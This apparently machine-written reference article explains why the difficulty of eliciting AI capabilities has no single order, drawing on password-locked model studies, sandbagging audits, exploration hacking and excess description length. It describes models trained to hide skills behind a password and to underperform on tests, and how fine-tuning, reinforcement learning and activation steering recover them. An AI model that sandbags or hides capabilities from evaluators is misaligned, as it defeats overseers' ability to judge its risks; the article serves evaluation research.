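# Why the difficulty of eliciting AI capabilities has no single order: knowledge, skills and long agentic tasks

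## Elicitation, and the assumption that its difficulty has one order

Capability elicitation is any procedure meant to bring out an AI model's best performance on a task. Training on a very large body of text leaves a language model with abilities that nobody has listed. How much of any one ability appears in a test depends on how the tester words the request, which tools the model can use and how long it may work. A company or government office that wants to know whether a model could help someone break into a computer network therefore tries many prompts, trains the model further on similar tasks, connects it to other software and lets it run for longer.

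A model's test score is a lower bound on what it can do. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 programming problems. Luck aside, it can solve at least those 40. Some of the other 60 may be beyond it, and others may have needed only a clearer instruction or a second attempt. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of elicitation techniques, cites numerous cases of latent capabilities being discovered in a model, sometimes long after its release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review backed by 29 governments, performance depends so heavily on the test examples and the prompt that it is difficult to prove with high confidence that a system cannot perform some dangerous task. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came from a meeting of more than 100 scientists and officials, applies the same reasoning to harm: the worst behaviour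 that testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst that could happen. The one exception is that a score may overstate a model's ability if the test questions were in its training data, because the model may be reciting answers.

A score reported without the elicitation method is therefore hard to interpret. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) argue that a claim about a model's capabilities that omits the elicitation is really a claim about a test configuration. In their audit of the academic literature, only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models (models trained to write out their reasoning before answering) disclosed whether the reasoning was switched on.

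To judge how dangerous a model could be, an evaluator needs an upper bound on its performance. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, even defines elicitation as a procedure that upper bounds performance. A test result alone gives only a lower bound, so the evaluator must also argue that the elicitation was good enough. One tempting argument assumes that capabilities have a single order of difficulty, so that a tester who has brought out one that is hard to elicit must have brought out the easier ones too.

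### Five levers

Prompting changes only the text that the model receives. The tester may ask the model to split the task into parts, give it worked examples, or tell it to reason in writing before it answers. The natural measure of effort is the number of prompts tried. Prompting takes few resources but is hard to make systematic, and Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that it may miss capabilities.

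Supervised fine-tuning is further training in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Effort here is measured in examples or training steps. The method is limited by whoever writes the examples, and the way humans do a task may not be the best way for a model to do it. Redwood Research's essay mentions RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks where AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as human participants. An agent trained to copy the humans might well have done worse.

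Reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers. The model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This can produce strategies that no human would have demonstrated. But training can't reinforce a capability that never appears in any of the model's attempts.

Scaffolds and inference budgets do not change the trained model. A scaffold, or harness, is the software around the model that gives it tools such as a web browser or a command line, manages its memory and controls when it is called again. Work on a scaffold is mostly engineering labour, which is hard to measure. The inference budget is the computation the model may use on a task when it is run, usually measured in tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. A larger budget allows longer reasoning before the answer, or several attempts from which to choose.

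*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, the British government's AI Security Institute's account of its own practice, cites research estimating that elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The institute also says, without giving figures, that current methods often transfer poorly across models and tasks, which counts against a single order of difficulty.

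One elicitation method also cannot substitute for another. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model gives no estimate of how much it would gain from tools or a scaffold.

### Possessing a capability and exhibiting it

Greenblatt and colleagues give an informal account of capability, saying they know of no rigorous one. A system *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. Their example is translating single words from French to English. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that contains a French–English dictionary is not, because a model that knew no French could then score well by looking words up.

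The condition rules out trivial successes but leaves many cases in between unsettled, such as a prompt that contains ten translated words or a page of grammar. METR (2024), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous autonomous abilities, draws a comparable line in its guidelines for evaluators. The prompt may include general facts that help with every task, such as the current date or how the tools work. A failure does not count against the model if it lacked such facts, but does count if it lacked a hint that only one task needs.

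Under these definitions, one good prompt is enough to show that a model has a capability, but no number of failed prompts can show that it lacks one. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability *hidden* from a developer or auditor when a prompt that elicits it exists and that party does not know it. The definition of possession also leaves out anything that no prompt can elicit but a little fine-tuning could. It fits the threat from a person who can only send the model text, but it is too narrow for someone who has a copy of the model and can retrain it.

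Once training counts as elicitation, the dictionary problem returns in another form, because training can also teach a model new capabilities. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) distinguishes making already accessible behaviours more likely from expanding the set of behaviours a model can reach, and argues that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning always does only one of these. Supervised fine-tuning on good enough demonstrations may teach behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning that keeps the model close to its starting point may only amplify existing behaviour. With an ordinary model, it is often unclear which has happened. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a capability that their models show only in response to a password, so they knew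 it was there.

### Ceiling, gap and difficulty

The *ceiling* is the best performance the model can reach on a task by any method. Experimenters know it only when they planted the capability themselves. Greenblatt and colleagues did this, and their ceiling is the model's score with the password. In all other cases, experimenters have to use the best result so far in its place. The *elicitation gap* is the difference between the ceiling and the performance a given method obtains.

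*Elicitation difficulty* is the least effort with which a given method comes close to the ceiling. To make that exact, let C(t) be the ceiling on task t, and S_m(t, e) the score on t after effort e with method m. The following definition is this reference's own and does not come from the literature:

D_m(t) = the smallest effort e for which S_m(t, e) is at least 90% of C(t)

If the method never reaches 90% of the ceiling, D_m(t) is infinite. The 90% threshold is a convention, and it is misleading when the ceiling is close to the score from guessing. On a quiz with four options per question and a ceiling of 27%, the threshold is 24.3%. A model that guesses at random averages 25%, so it passes without any elicitation.

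Suppose a task has a ceiling of 60 points, and fine-tuning a model on four examples brings it to 45 points, a gap of 15, while eight examples bring it to 55. The 90% mark is 54 points, so the difficulty for fine-tuning is between five and eight examples. Now suppose someone builds a scaffold with which the same model scores 80. The 90% mark rises to 72, well above what the model reaches with eight examples. The task has become harder to elicit by fine-tuning, although the model has not changed. Any order of difficulty based on a provisional ceiling can therefore change when a better method raises that ceiling.

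Effort is also measured in different units for different methods. Without prices, nobody can say whether 50 examples are more or less effort than 50,000 tokens, so the sizes of D_m(t) can't be compared across methods. We can still compare the order of tasks by checking whether task A comes before task B under both methods.

### One order within a method, or one order for all

In its weak form, the ordering assumption is that tasks have one order of elicitation difficulty within a given method. The strong form is that this order is also the same for every method.

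Any list of numbers can be sorted, so the weak form is a substantive claim only because it adds two conditions. First, the order must hold from one model to the next, or an evaluator could not know it before testing. Second, at any given level of effort, a model that is near its ceiling on a harder task must be near its ceiling on every easier one.

In the 1940s Louis Guttman gave psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits, an exact statement of such an order, now called a Guttman scale. Take three items in an arithmetic test: addition, multiplication and long division. Pupils could produce eight patterns of passes and failures, but a Guttman scale allows only four: no passes, addition only, addition and multiplication, or all three. The total then fixes the whole pattern, so a pupil with two passes must have passed addition and multiplication. Any two pupils are also comparable,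 because one of them does at least as well as the other on every item. If a pupil passes long division but fails multiplication, the result is called a Guttman error. *The Attitudes to Ageing Questionnaire*, which applies this kind of scaling to a survey, describes such an error as an item pair endorsed in the unexpected direction.

The same idea applies to elicitation, with models replacing pupils and tasks replacing items. The weak form predicts a Guttman scale when the method and effort are held fixed. The strong form predicts one when each row is a combination of model, method and effort. However, "difficulty" means something different here, because a psychometric item is difficult if its mean score is low, whereas elicitation difficulty is the amount of effort required.

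Perfect Guttman scales are rare, and later methods allow for chance. The closest modern counterpart of the weak form is invariant item ordering, which *Measuring What Matters in Trial Operations* defines as a rank order of item difficulty that stays constant across all levels of the trait. An evaluator needs something like this to apply a difficulty order learned on last year's models to this year's models.

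Even with the method held fixed, language models cannot be ranked in one order that holds for every task. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) describes two models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, whose scores on 5,761 reasoning questions differ by only seven correct answers. One is better at putting adjectives in the right order, and the other is better at logical deductions about three objects. Their results do not fit a Guttman scale, which would require one model to do at least as well as the other on everything. Some reversals of this kind may have little to do with ability. In another pair of models from the same study, which one does better on a single task depends on whether the correct answer is A or C, which looks more like a bias towards one letter than a difference in skill.

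The best evidence for an order comes from pairs of problems in which one contains the other. In *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built pairs in which the steps or knowledge needed for the easy question are a proper subset of those needed for the hard one. In one pair, the easy question asks how many bedrooms two houses have if each has three, and the hard one adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks how many windows there are. They then estimated the probability that a model solves the easy question given that it has solved the hard one. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average of the models tested, at 92.2%, and the weakest model had 51.0%.

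GPT-4 Turbo solved about 88.6% of the easy questions overall (averaged over code, mathematics and instruction-following), so knowing that it had solved the hard question raised the estimate by fewer than four points, to 92.2%. For Llama2-70B-Chat, a weaker model, the same knowledge raised the estimate from about 54% to 79.8%. Success on the hard question was informative for every model in the study, but least so for those that were already good. These pairs are also the most favourable case, because the hard question contains the easy one, whereas neither a biology quiz nor a hacking exercise contains the other.

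Evaluators of dangerous capabilities rely on an order of elicitation difficulty because they mostly test a proxy task and use the result to judge the danger itself. Redwood Research's essay describes the proxy as similar to the dangerous task or as including easier components of it. Evaluators also use an order to decide where to save effort. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's policy of using fine-tuning and agentic tools only if preliminary evaluations cannot rule out a hazardous capability.

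METR uses this assumption in its guidelines to check the quality of elicitation. On tasks with an absolute level of difficulty, it expects the success rate to fall smoothly from nearly 1 on the easiest to nearly 0 on the hardest, and it treats a low success rate on relatively easy tasks as a possible sign of poor elicitation. This is a sensible way to catch mistakes, and a false alarm requires little more than a second look. But the check would miss poor elicitation that left the curve smooth, even if every success rate on it were well below what the model could achieve.

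### Three ways for the order to fail

People tend to rank tasks by how hard they find them, but this order often doesn't match how hard it is to elicit good performance from models. *AraLingBench* (2025), a test of Arabic linguistics with questions labelled by humans for difficulty, found a median accuracy of 58% on easy questions, 50% on medium ones and 54% on hard ones. One model, Qwen3-8B-Base, scored 73.1% on the hard questions and 50.0% on the medium ones. The human labels still matched some results. Accuracy on syntax questions fell steadily as the labelled difficulty rose, and the leading models' accuracy fell slightly across the levels, from 76% to 69%. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), which studied the automatic marking of short student answers, found no reliable link between how well human markers agreed on an item and how well language models did on it.

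Other work finds more agreement. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that language models struggle with the same sentence structures as people, though not necessarily in the same way. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) examines a related question, whether models can predict which exam items students find hard. The models' predictions matched human difficulty weakly (a rank correlation of 0.34 for GPT-5) and agreed more with one another. However, a model that predicts students' difficulties poorly can still struggle with the same items they do.

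All of these studies compare scores or predictions, and none measures the effort needed to raise a score. A model that refuses a task on ethical grounds scores zero on it, but METR lists such refusals among the failures that a small amount of fine-tuning is likely to remove. The task would then rank near the top for ease of elicitation despite ranking at the bottom by score.

**The order reverses between methods.** The numbers in the table below are invented. Each cell gives D_m(t), the least effort that brings the model to 90% of its ceiling.

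| Task | Supervised fine-tuning (examples) | Larger inference budget (tokens per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz on laboratory safety rules | 400 | 2,000 |
| Repair of a broken program | 5 | 60,000 |

Program repair is easier to elicit than the quiz with fine-tuning, but harder with a larger inference budget. Each column has an order, so the weak form of the assumption holds and only the strong form fails. Suppose an evaluator has learned from the right-hand column that repair is the harder task. She fine-tunes the model on 50 examples of each task, sees the repair score reach its ceiling, and wrongly concludes that the quiz score has too, when the quiz needs 400 examples. Another evaluator, with a budget of 10,000 tokens, elicits the quiz capability but not the repair capability. In Guttman's terms, the two evaluators' results are incomparable, because each succeeds where the other fails.

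There is reason to expect such reversals, because elicitation methods depend on different conditions. Fine-tuning requires good demonstrations, reinforcement learning requires that the model sometimes succeed unaided, and a longer inference budget requires a task that benefits from further reasoning. A task can easily meet one of these conditions and not another, though how often real tasks do so is an empirical question.

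**More effort can lower the score.** D_m(t) is the least effort that suffices, but twice as much may not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model reaches 95% of its ceiling on a task after 20 examples but falls to 70% after 2,000 because it has overfitted to them. An evaluator who went straight to 2,000 examples would miss the better result. If a second task needs 500 examples and its score then holds steady, she would find the model near its ceiling on the harder task and well below it on the easier one, so even the weak form of the assumption fails within a single method.

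METR's guidelines describe two ways this can happen. An agent that reasons very carefully and checks each step may run out of tokens before it finishes. An agent whose elicitation fits its practice tasks too closely may do worse on the real test. METR draws these from experience and calls its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", so they give evaluators reason to look for the effect but don't show how large it is. When METR suspects that an agent is overfitted, it would ideally have evaluators run a less closely fitted one to see whether it scores higher.

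## Models with hidden skills: few examples unlock code, hundreds are needed for a knowledge quiz

Greenblatt and colleagues studied when fine-tuning brings out a capability that a model has but does not show. Natural cases are rare, so they planted hidden capabilities in their own models. The experiments are from 2024 and used small models, but they compare several tasks under two kinds of training.

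### How the lock works

A password-locked model starts as an ordinary model of about 7 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tune it on strong and weak answers to the same kind of problem, so that it learns to give a strong answer when the password appears before and after the problem, and a weak answer otherwise. The strong answers mostly come from the model itself, in some cases after extra training on the task. The weak answers come from a worse model, which the researchers have trained to imitate the strong answers so that it at least attempts the problems.

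The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Four-fifths of the weak examples had a different phrase instead, such as a remark about swordfish, so that the model would respond to the password rather than to any added sentence.

Without the password, the locked model performs about as badly as the weak model. The ceiling is the locked model's score with the password, and an elicitation method has to bring the model up to that score without using the password. The researchers used separate problems for locking, elicitation and testing, so a model could not raise its score by remembering problems from an earlier stage.

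They ran the main experiments on four tasks.

| Task | What the model must write | Problems | Model with the lock | Good demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | A working program | 3,837 | DeepSeek-7B Coder | GPT-4's programs |
| MATH | A worked solution to a maths problem | 12,500 | DeepSeek-7B Math | GPT-4's solutions |
| Code critiques | An explanation of the mistake in a faulty program | 3,726 | DeepSeek-7B Coder | GPT-4's explanations |
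| MMLU | One letter, in a multiple-choice exam on subjects from law to virology | 15,439 | Mistral-7B | The correct letters |

The weak model was Pythia-1B, except on MMLU, where it was the larger Pythia-7B. Critiques are the hardest of these tasks to grade. Greenblatt and colleagues counted a critique as valid if a program that compares the meaning of texts rated it close enough to GPT-4's explanation. They set the cut-off after labelling 50 critiques by hand. They call this method imperfect but much cheaper than grading with GPT-4.

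### One program or several hundred letters

The first experiment gave the locked models good demonstrations without the password. On the three tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred demonstrations.

Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that answer length may explain the difference, because a long answer gives the model more information and is harder to memorise. A competent program differs in many places from what the model writes when it imitates Pythia-1B. The correct answer to a four-option question carries at most two bits of information, and the model can memorise that the answer to that one question is C. A weak model that guesses will also be right about a quarter of the time, so many of the MMLU examples don't train the model away from imitating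 a weak one.

MMLU needs hundreds of times as many distinct examples as code generation but a similar number of training steps. With fewer than 256 examples, the researchers repeated them until the model had processed 256, 512 or 1,024 in total, and reported whichever total worked best. A single demonstration was therefore used at least 256 times, while a set of 256 different examples was used one, two or four times. The quiz is far more expensive to elicit for an evaluator who pays experts to write demonstrations, but it costs about the same as code generation for one who already has plenty of them and pays only for computing.

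MMLU also differs from the other tasks in ways besides answer length. Greenblatt and colleagues trained on it with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) one-tenth of the rate for the other tasks. They also strengthened its lock by using the correct letters as the strong answers and by training the model to stay weak even when the prompt contained a correctly answered question. And MMLU tests more than stored facts, since it includes abstract algebra and formal logic. The result is therefore poor evidence that knowledge is harder to elicit than skill.

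A later experiment with a larger model fits the answer-length explanation. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a study by the AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, locked two copies of Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times the size of those from 2024. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and the locked copies did it by imitating an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on one correct demonstration of a task fully restored the hidden performance on that task. The tasks included GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions that the model reasons through in writing before it answers. Multiple choice therefore doesn't always require hundreds of examples. But no task in the study's main exercise asked for a letter without reasoning, so it remains open whether a model this size would still need hundreds of examples for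 that.

Hidden skills can also be restored without retraining the model. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) measured how a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, differ between its locked and unlocked states. They then set the activations to the unlocked value at a few layers while the model answered. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this restored 94 to 101% of the hidden multiple-choice performance, about as much as fine-tuning did. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the adjustment.

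This count isn't comparable with the few hundred examples from 2024, because the unlocked half of each pair came from running the model with the password, which an evaluator would not have. But it suggests that unlocking the quiz ability takes only a small change to the model, which fine-tuning on single letters may be slow to find.

### MATH and critiques change places

Supervised fine-tuning elicits MATH performance more easily than critiques. A few demonstrations bring MATH performance close to the ceiling, but critique performance levels off well below its ceiling, no matter how many reference critiques the model trains on.

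Greenblatt and colleagues then tried reinforcement learning. The locked model got no demonstrations from the elicitation stage, only a score of 1 or 0 for each of its own answers. In one method, expert iteration, the model answers 640 problems and the researchers fine-tune it on the best 64 answers, repeating this for 50 rounds. In another, iterated direct preference optimisation, the model writes two answers to each problem and training shifts it towards the better one. Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance on critiques and code, but did badly on MATH when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B.

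The order of the two tasks therefore depends on the method, which contradicts the strong form of the ordering assumption. Suppose an evaluator uses reinforcement learning but relies on the order from supervised fine-tuning. If the model succeeds on critiques, the evaluator would conclude that training had brought out its maths ability too, when most of that ability may still be hidden.

The reversal is partly due to how the researchers set the critique ceiling. They fine-tuned the strong critique model on reference critiques and then applied iterated preference optimisation, using the same similarity measure that later decided which critiques were valid. Supervised fine-tuning on the reference critiques repeats only the first step, while reinforcement learning repeats something close to the second. Greenblatt and colleagues think this is probably why supervised fine-tuning falls short.

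They checked this by fine-tuning the locked models on the strong model's answers instead of GPT-4's. (On MMLU, where the strong answers were just the correct letters, a Mistral-7B model trained on such letters supplied the demonstrations.) The models then came very close to the ceiling on every task, including critiques. So supervised fine-tuning can elicit good critiques, but it needs demonstrations like those the model itself would produce at its best. An evaluator without the password has no easy way to get those.

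Whether MATH or critiques is harder to elicit therefore depends on the available demonstrations and the locked model's starting ability, as well as on the method. The order reverses for the size of the elicitation gap, but it may not reverse for the least effort needed to reach 90% of the ceiling, because recovering "most" of the hidden performance could leave the model above or below that threshold.

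Worse demonstrations lower scores on other tasks too. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models on answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models scored higher than Llama-7B but often stayed far below the ceiling. They point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens any conclusion drawn from such a test. More demonstrations would not have solved the problem, because the limit is their quality.

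### Why reinforcement learning needs some early successes

Reinforcement learning did badly on MATH because of an exploration failure. A model that imitates Pythia-1B almost never solves a problem, so training has almost no correct solutions to reinforce.

Suppose that 5% of the model's attempts are correct. With the round size from expert iteration, 640 attempts would contain about 32 correct answers, all of which would go into the training set of 64. About half of that set would then be correct, ten times the model's own success rate, so the model should do better in the next round.

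Now suppose that only one attempt in 10,000 is correct. A round then has about a 6% chance of containing any correct answer. In the other 94% of rounds every answer scores 0, so the "best" 64 are a random selection of wrong answers, and training on them gives the model no information about how to solve the problems. If the success rate doesn't change, we'd expect about three correct answers in all 50 rounds, or 32,000 attempts. Each would probably be in a training set with 63 wrong ones.

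Preference optimisation has the same weakness, because it learns only from pairs in which one answer scored higher. With 1,100 problems and two answers to each, a 5% success rate gives about 105 useful pairs per pass through the problems. A rate of one in 10,000 gives one useful pair every four or five passes.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tested an extreme lock that makes the model write random tokens when the password is missing. As they expected, reinforcement learning failed because the model produced no good answers to reinforce. Supervised fine-tuning needed only slightly more examples than usual, because the demonstrations supplied good answers.

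These are extreme starting points. Roger and Greenblatt's *Stress-testing capability elicitation by training* reports that reinforcement learning usually works on these models and that the starting model has to be really bad for it to fail. When it does fail, brief fine-tuning on as few as 16 answers from a mediocre model can raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work. Fine-tuning first also often lets reinforcement learning reach a high score in fewer steps, but the fine-tuning should stop earlier than the test score would suggest.

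In one case, more effort within the same method lowered the score. The researchers replaced the 0-or-1 reward for programs with a more detailed rating from GPT-3.5. Learning was faster at first, but performance eventually got worse because the highest-rated programs were not always correct.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained newer reasoning models to underperform on certain tasks. They found that reinforcement learning could fail to restore the suppressed skills, while supervised fine-tuning on example traces restored them quickly.

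*Password-locked models*, an earlier forum post that set out the idea, proposed an order for the elicitation methods. It claimed that locked models could look much weaker than they are under prompting, and sometimes under reinforcement learning, but not under supervised fine-tuning on high-quality demonstrations. The critique results fit this claim only if "high-quality" means close to the model's own best answers. GPT-4's explanations were high-quality in the ordinary sense, but reinforcement learning still did better than fine-tuning on them.

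### Unlocking one task often unlocks others

The same experiments also give evidence for an order. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on demonstrations from one part of a task and tested them on all of it. In MATH, demonstrations from algebra alone unlocked geometry and number theory, and demonstrations from one difficulty level unlocked the others. When they locked one model on both code and MATH, training on either recovered performance on both. On MMLU, training generalised less evenly, and the results depended on which subject the examples came from.

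Giving each subject its own password did not stop the spread, although those locks were weaker to begin with. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that, on MMLU, correctness in general may be more salient to the model than correctness in biology, so training on correct biology answers moves it towards correct answers in every subject.

An evaluator who has elicited hard algebra from a model has probably elicited easy geometry as well. But training on easy problems also unlocks hard ones, whereas a true order of difficulty would support only the inference from hard to easy. The pattern looks more like a single switch that controls the whole task. If so, success on some problems is evidence about the rest of that task, but not about tasks controlled by a different switch.

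Taylor and colleagues studied two locked models. Cedar underperformed on many kinds of task, while Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises in which the model works with software tools. Training Cedar on one demonstration from almost any task improved its performance on the others. Training on a single science question, for example, raised its score on the hacking exercises by 17 percentage points. Only a demonstration of a winning game of noughts and crosses failed to improve performance on the other tasks, probably because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the moves.

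Oak's gains barely spread from one task to another. A demonstration from a set of reasoning puzzles raised its score on those puzzles by 7 points but did not raise its hacking score. Oak and Cedar came from the same Llama model and were tested on the same hacking exercises, but the researchers had trained them to hide the ability in different ways, so how far gains spread can't depend on the tasks alone. An evaluator of an ordinary model does not know whether its weaknesses have one common cause, as Cedar's did, or separate ones.

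Greenblatt and colleagues tested a related shortcut. They left one subject out of the locking and then fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from that subject. This did not make the model easier to unlock, because the lock had spread to the omitted subject. They describe the approach as not very effective, although it needed about as many examples as an ordinary locked model did.

### How far the results reach

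The number of examples needed to unlock a skill depends partly on how the model was locked. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models on a toy task, applying simple functions to short strings of digits. Models that had learned the locked behaviour from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. Among the fine-tuned models, those locked with more data were also harder to unlock. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that a short training run at a low learning rate did not lock the model at all, but produced an average of the locked and unlocked behaviour.

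On two of the four tasks, the lock was also slightly brittle. Fine-tuning the locked model on a few of the weak model's answers raised its score a little, even though those answers contain nothing worth learning. Greenblatt and colleagues think this explains only a small part of their results.

A more serious doubt is whether planted abilities resemble natural ones. The locked models had trained on strong answers shortly before, so good performance was unusually *salient*, meaning that a small push in any suitable direction could bring it back. An ability that a model picked up by chance from its training text may be much harder to find. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about ordinary elicitation failures. Reinforcement learning may also have been easier than usual, because the weak model had learned by imitating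 the strong one and so produced at least a few good answers.

The 2024 numbers come from 7-billion-parameter models that did no extended reasoning, so they are best treated as historical. Later work has extended parts of the experiment to larger models, but small models are still common. For example, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) compares four ways of installing a lock, using models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

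A password-locked model may have abilities that don't appear even when it is unlocked, because the password restores only what the researchers hid. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 13 percentage points. After their main exercise had ended, Taylor and colleagues trained the model on one correct demonstration, and the score rose by about 35 points. They also got smaller gains of the same sort from models with no lock, including 10 points on the science questions for one model.

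## Skills that prompting misses and a very small fine-tune recovers

A model can fail at a task under every prompt a tester tries, then succeed after very little training. *The Elicitation Game* found this with models trained to hide their skills. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it for code generation, at least in the new kind of locked model that the study introduced. In the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues, fine-tuning needed far more examples for multiple-choice questions than for code. Together, the two studies suggest that multiple-choice ability is easier to elicit than coding ability by prompting but harder by fine-tuning. The evidence for this reversal is weaker than if it had appeared within one experiment, because the studies hid the skills in different ways.

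Prompting can fail where training works because a prompt changes only the text the model reads. The tester has to guess a wording that produces the right behaviour, and a failed guess gives little hint of a better one. Fine-tuning starts from a correct answer and calculates, for each parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers), which direction of change would make that answer more likely. If the model already has nearly everything the task needs, a tiny change in the right direction may be enough, even if nobody has found a prompt that has the same effect.

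### A hundred parameters out of billions

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, measured how small that change can be. They fine-tuned only a random selection of parameters and calculated how much of the gap this closed between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. For instance, if the pretrained model scores 20 and the fully fine-tuned one 80, a score of 50 closes half of the gap and a score of 77 closes 95%.

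Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, while recovering 95% took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, and model sizes and families. It also held for reasoning models, and when models had more computation for their answers.

In a model with 8 billion parameters, 100 parameters are one in 80 million. Even the usual fine-tuning methods designed to train few parameters train far more than that. The best known, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, called an adapter. A typical adapter has about 131,000 parameters for a single grid of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, and a large model has many such grids.

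Because the experimenters chose the parameters at random, they didn't need to know where in the model the skill was. A careful choice might need fewer parameters, so the counts are upper bounds on the smallest number that would work.

It would also be hard to fit a new skill into a hundred parameters. If each is a 32-bit number, they hold at most 400 bytes, about three sentences of plain text. This argument is much weaker for the 95% figure, because fifty thousand parameters could in principle hold 200,000 bytes, the length of a short book. In practice, training stores far less than that.

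The number of parameters needed depends on how much of the gap the evaluator wants to close. The share recovered follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grows, and going from half to 95% can take a hundred times as many. This could change the order of two tasks. In an invented example, task A needs 10 parameters to close half of its gap and 20,000 to close 95%, while task B needs 100 and 2,000. Task A is then easier to elicit at the lower threshold and task B at the higher one. Both tasks would fit within the reported ranges, so the ranges alone don't establish that tasks keep the same order, even for this one method.

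Full fine-tuning is also an imperfect reference point because it may teach the model something new, in which case part of the "gap" was never a hidden ability.

### Counting bits instead of examples

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *eliciting* a capability from *teaching* one. Fine-tuning elicits a capability when it brings out structure that the model already had but did not readily use, and teaches one when it adds predictive structure that the model lacked. The two can look identical in test scores, since a model with a latent skill and a model without it may start from the same score and both improve with training.

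Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is the amount of useful information that the model gets from its training examples. Information here means the length of the shortest message that would convey the answer to someone who has the model's predictions. An answer takes 1 bit if the model gives it a probability of one half, 2 bits if the probability is one quarter, and 0 bits if the model is certain of it.

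Donoway and colleagues explain the calculation with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on exactly how to train it. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers, and she wants Bob to end up with the same trained model.

1. Alice sends the first answer, in a code based on the model's current predictions. If the answer surprises the model, the message is long.
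2. Both train their copies on that answer, so the copies stay identical.
3. Alice sends the second answer, using the updated model, and so on to the last. As the model improves, the messages get shorter.
4. Add up the lengths of all the messages. This total is the *prequential description length*. Bob can go through the same answers again for further training without any new message.
5. Measure how many bits the final model still needs, on average, for the answer to a new question. Multiply by the number of training examples, and subtract the result from the total.

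In symbols, with n training examples:

EDL = [ℓ₀(1) + ℓ₁(2) + … + ℓₙ₋₁(n)] − n × L

Here ℓᵢ₋₁(i) is the loss on answer i under the model trained on the answers before it, and L is the average loss on a new answer under the final model. The subtraction removes the loss that training could not eliminate.

The simplest check on the EDL uses random answers. Suppose a quiz has four options per question and the "correct" ones are chosen at random. Sending a hundred answers takes 200 bits. Even if the model memorises them all, a hundred new answers would still take 200 bits, so the EDL is zero. Long, compute-heavy training doesn't raise it if the model learns nothing that carries over to new questions.

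Bits are also a better unit than examples for comparing tasks with long answers to tasks with short ones. A program of 200 tokens at 2 bits each carries as much information as 200 one-letter quiz answers, so counting bits could remove much of the difference between code and quizzes in the password-locked models.

### Eight rules and a hundred concepts

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show how the two kinds of learning differ, and two of these models are useful to compare with specific numbers.

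As an example of elicitation, suppose a model can already apply eight rules for answering a question but hasn't been shown which one the tester wants. One rule might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", and another with "a simple addition problem". Suppose also that the eight rules give eight different answers to the first training question, and the model assigns them equal probability. Encoding the correct answer then takes 3 bits, because 2³ = 8. That answer also identifies the right rule, so encoding later answers takes no more bits. The EDL is therefore 3 bits after the first example and still 3 bits after a thousand.

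In a simple example of teaching, a task consists of a hundred unrelated concepts, and the model learns each one from a single example. Its loss is 3 bits on a question about a concept it hasn't learned and zero once it has learned the concept. The examples arrive at random, so some concepts come up repeatedly before others appear at all.

| Training examples | Eliciting: total EDL (bits) | Eliciting: EDL per example | Teaching: total EDL (bits) | Teaching: EDL per example |
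|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 3 | 0.03 | 80 | 0.80 |
| 180 | 3 | 0.017 | 162 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.003 | 300 | 0.30 |

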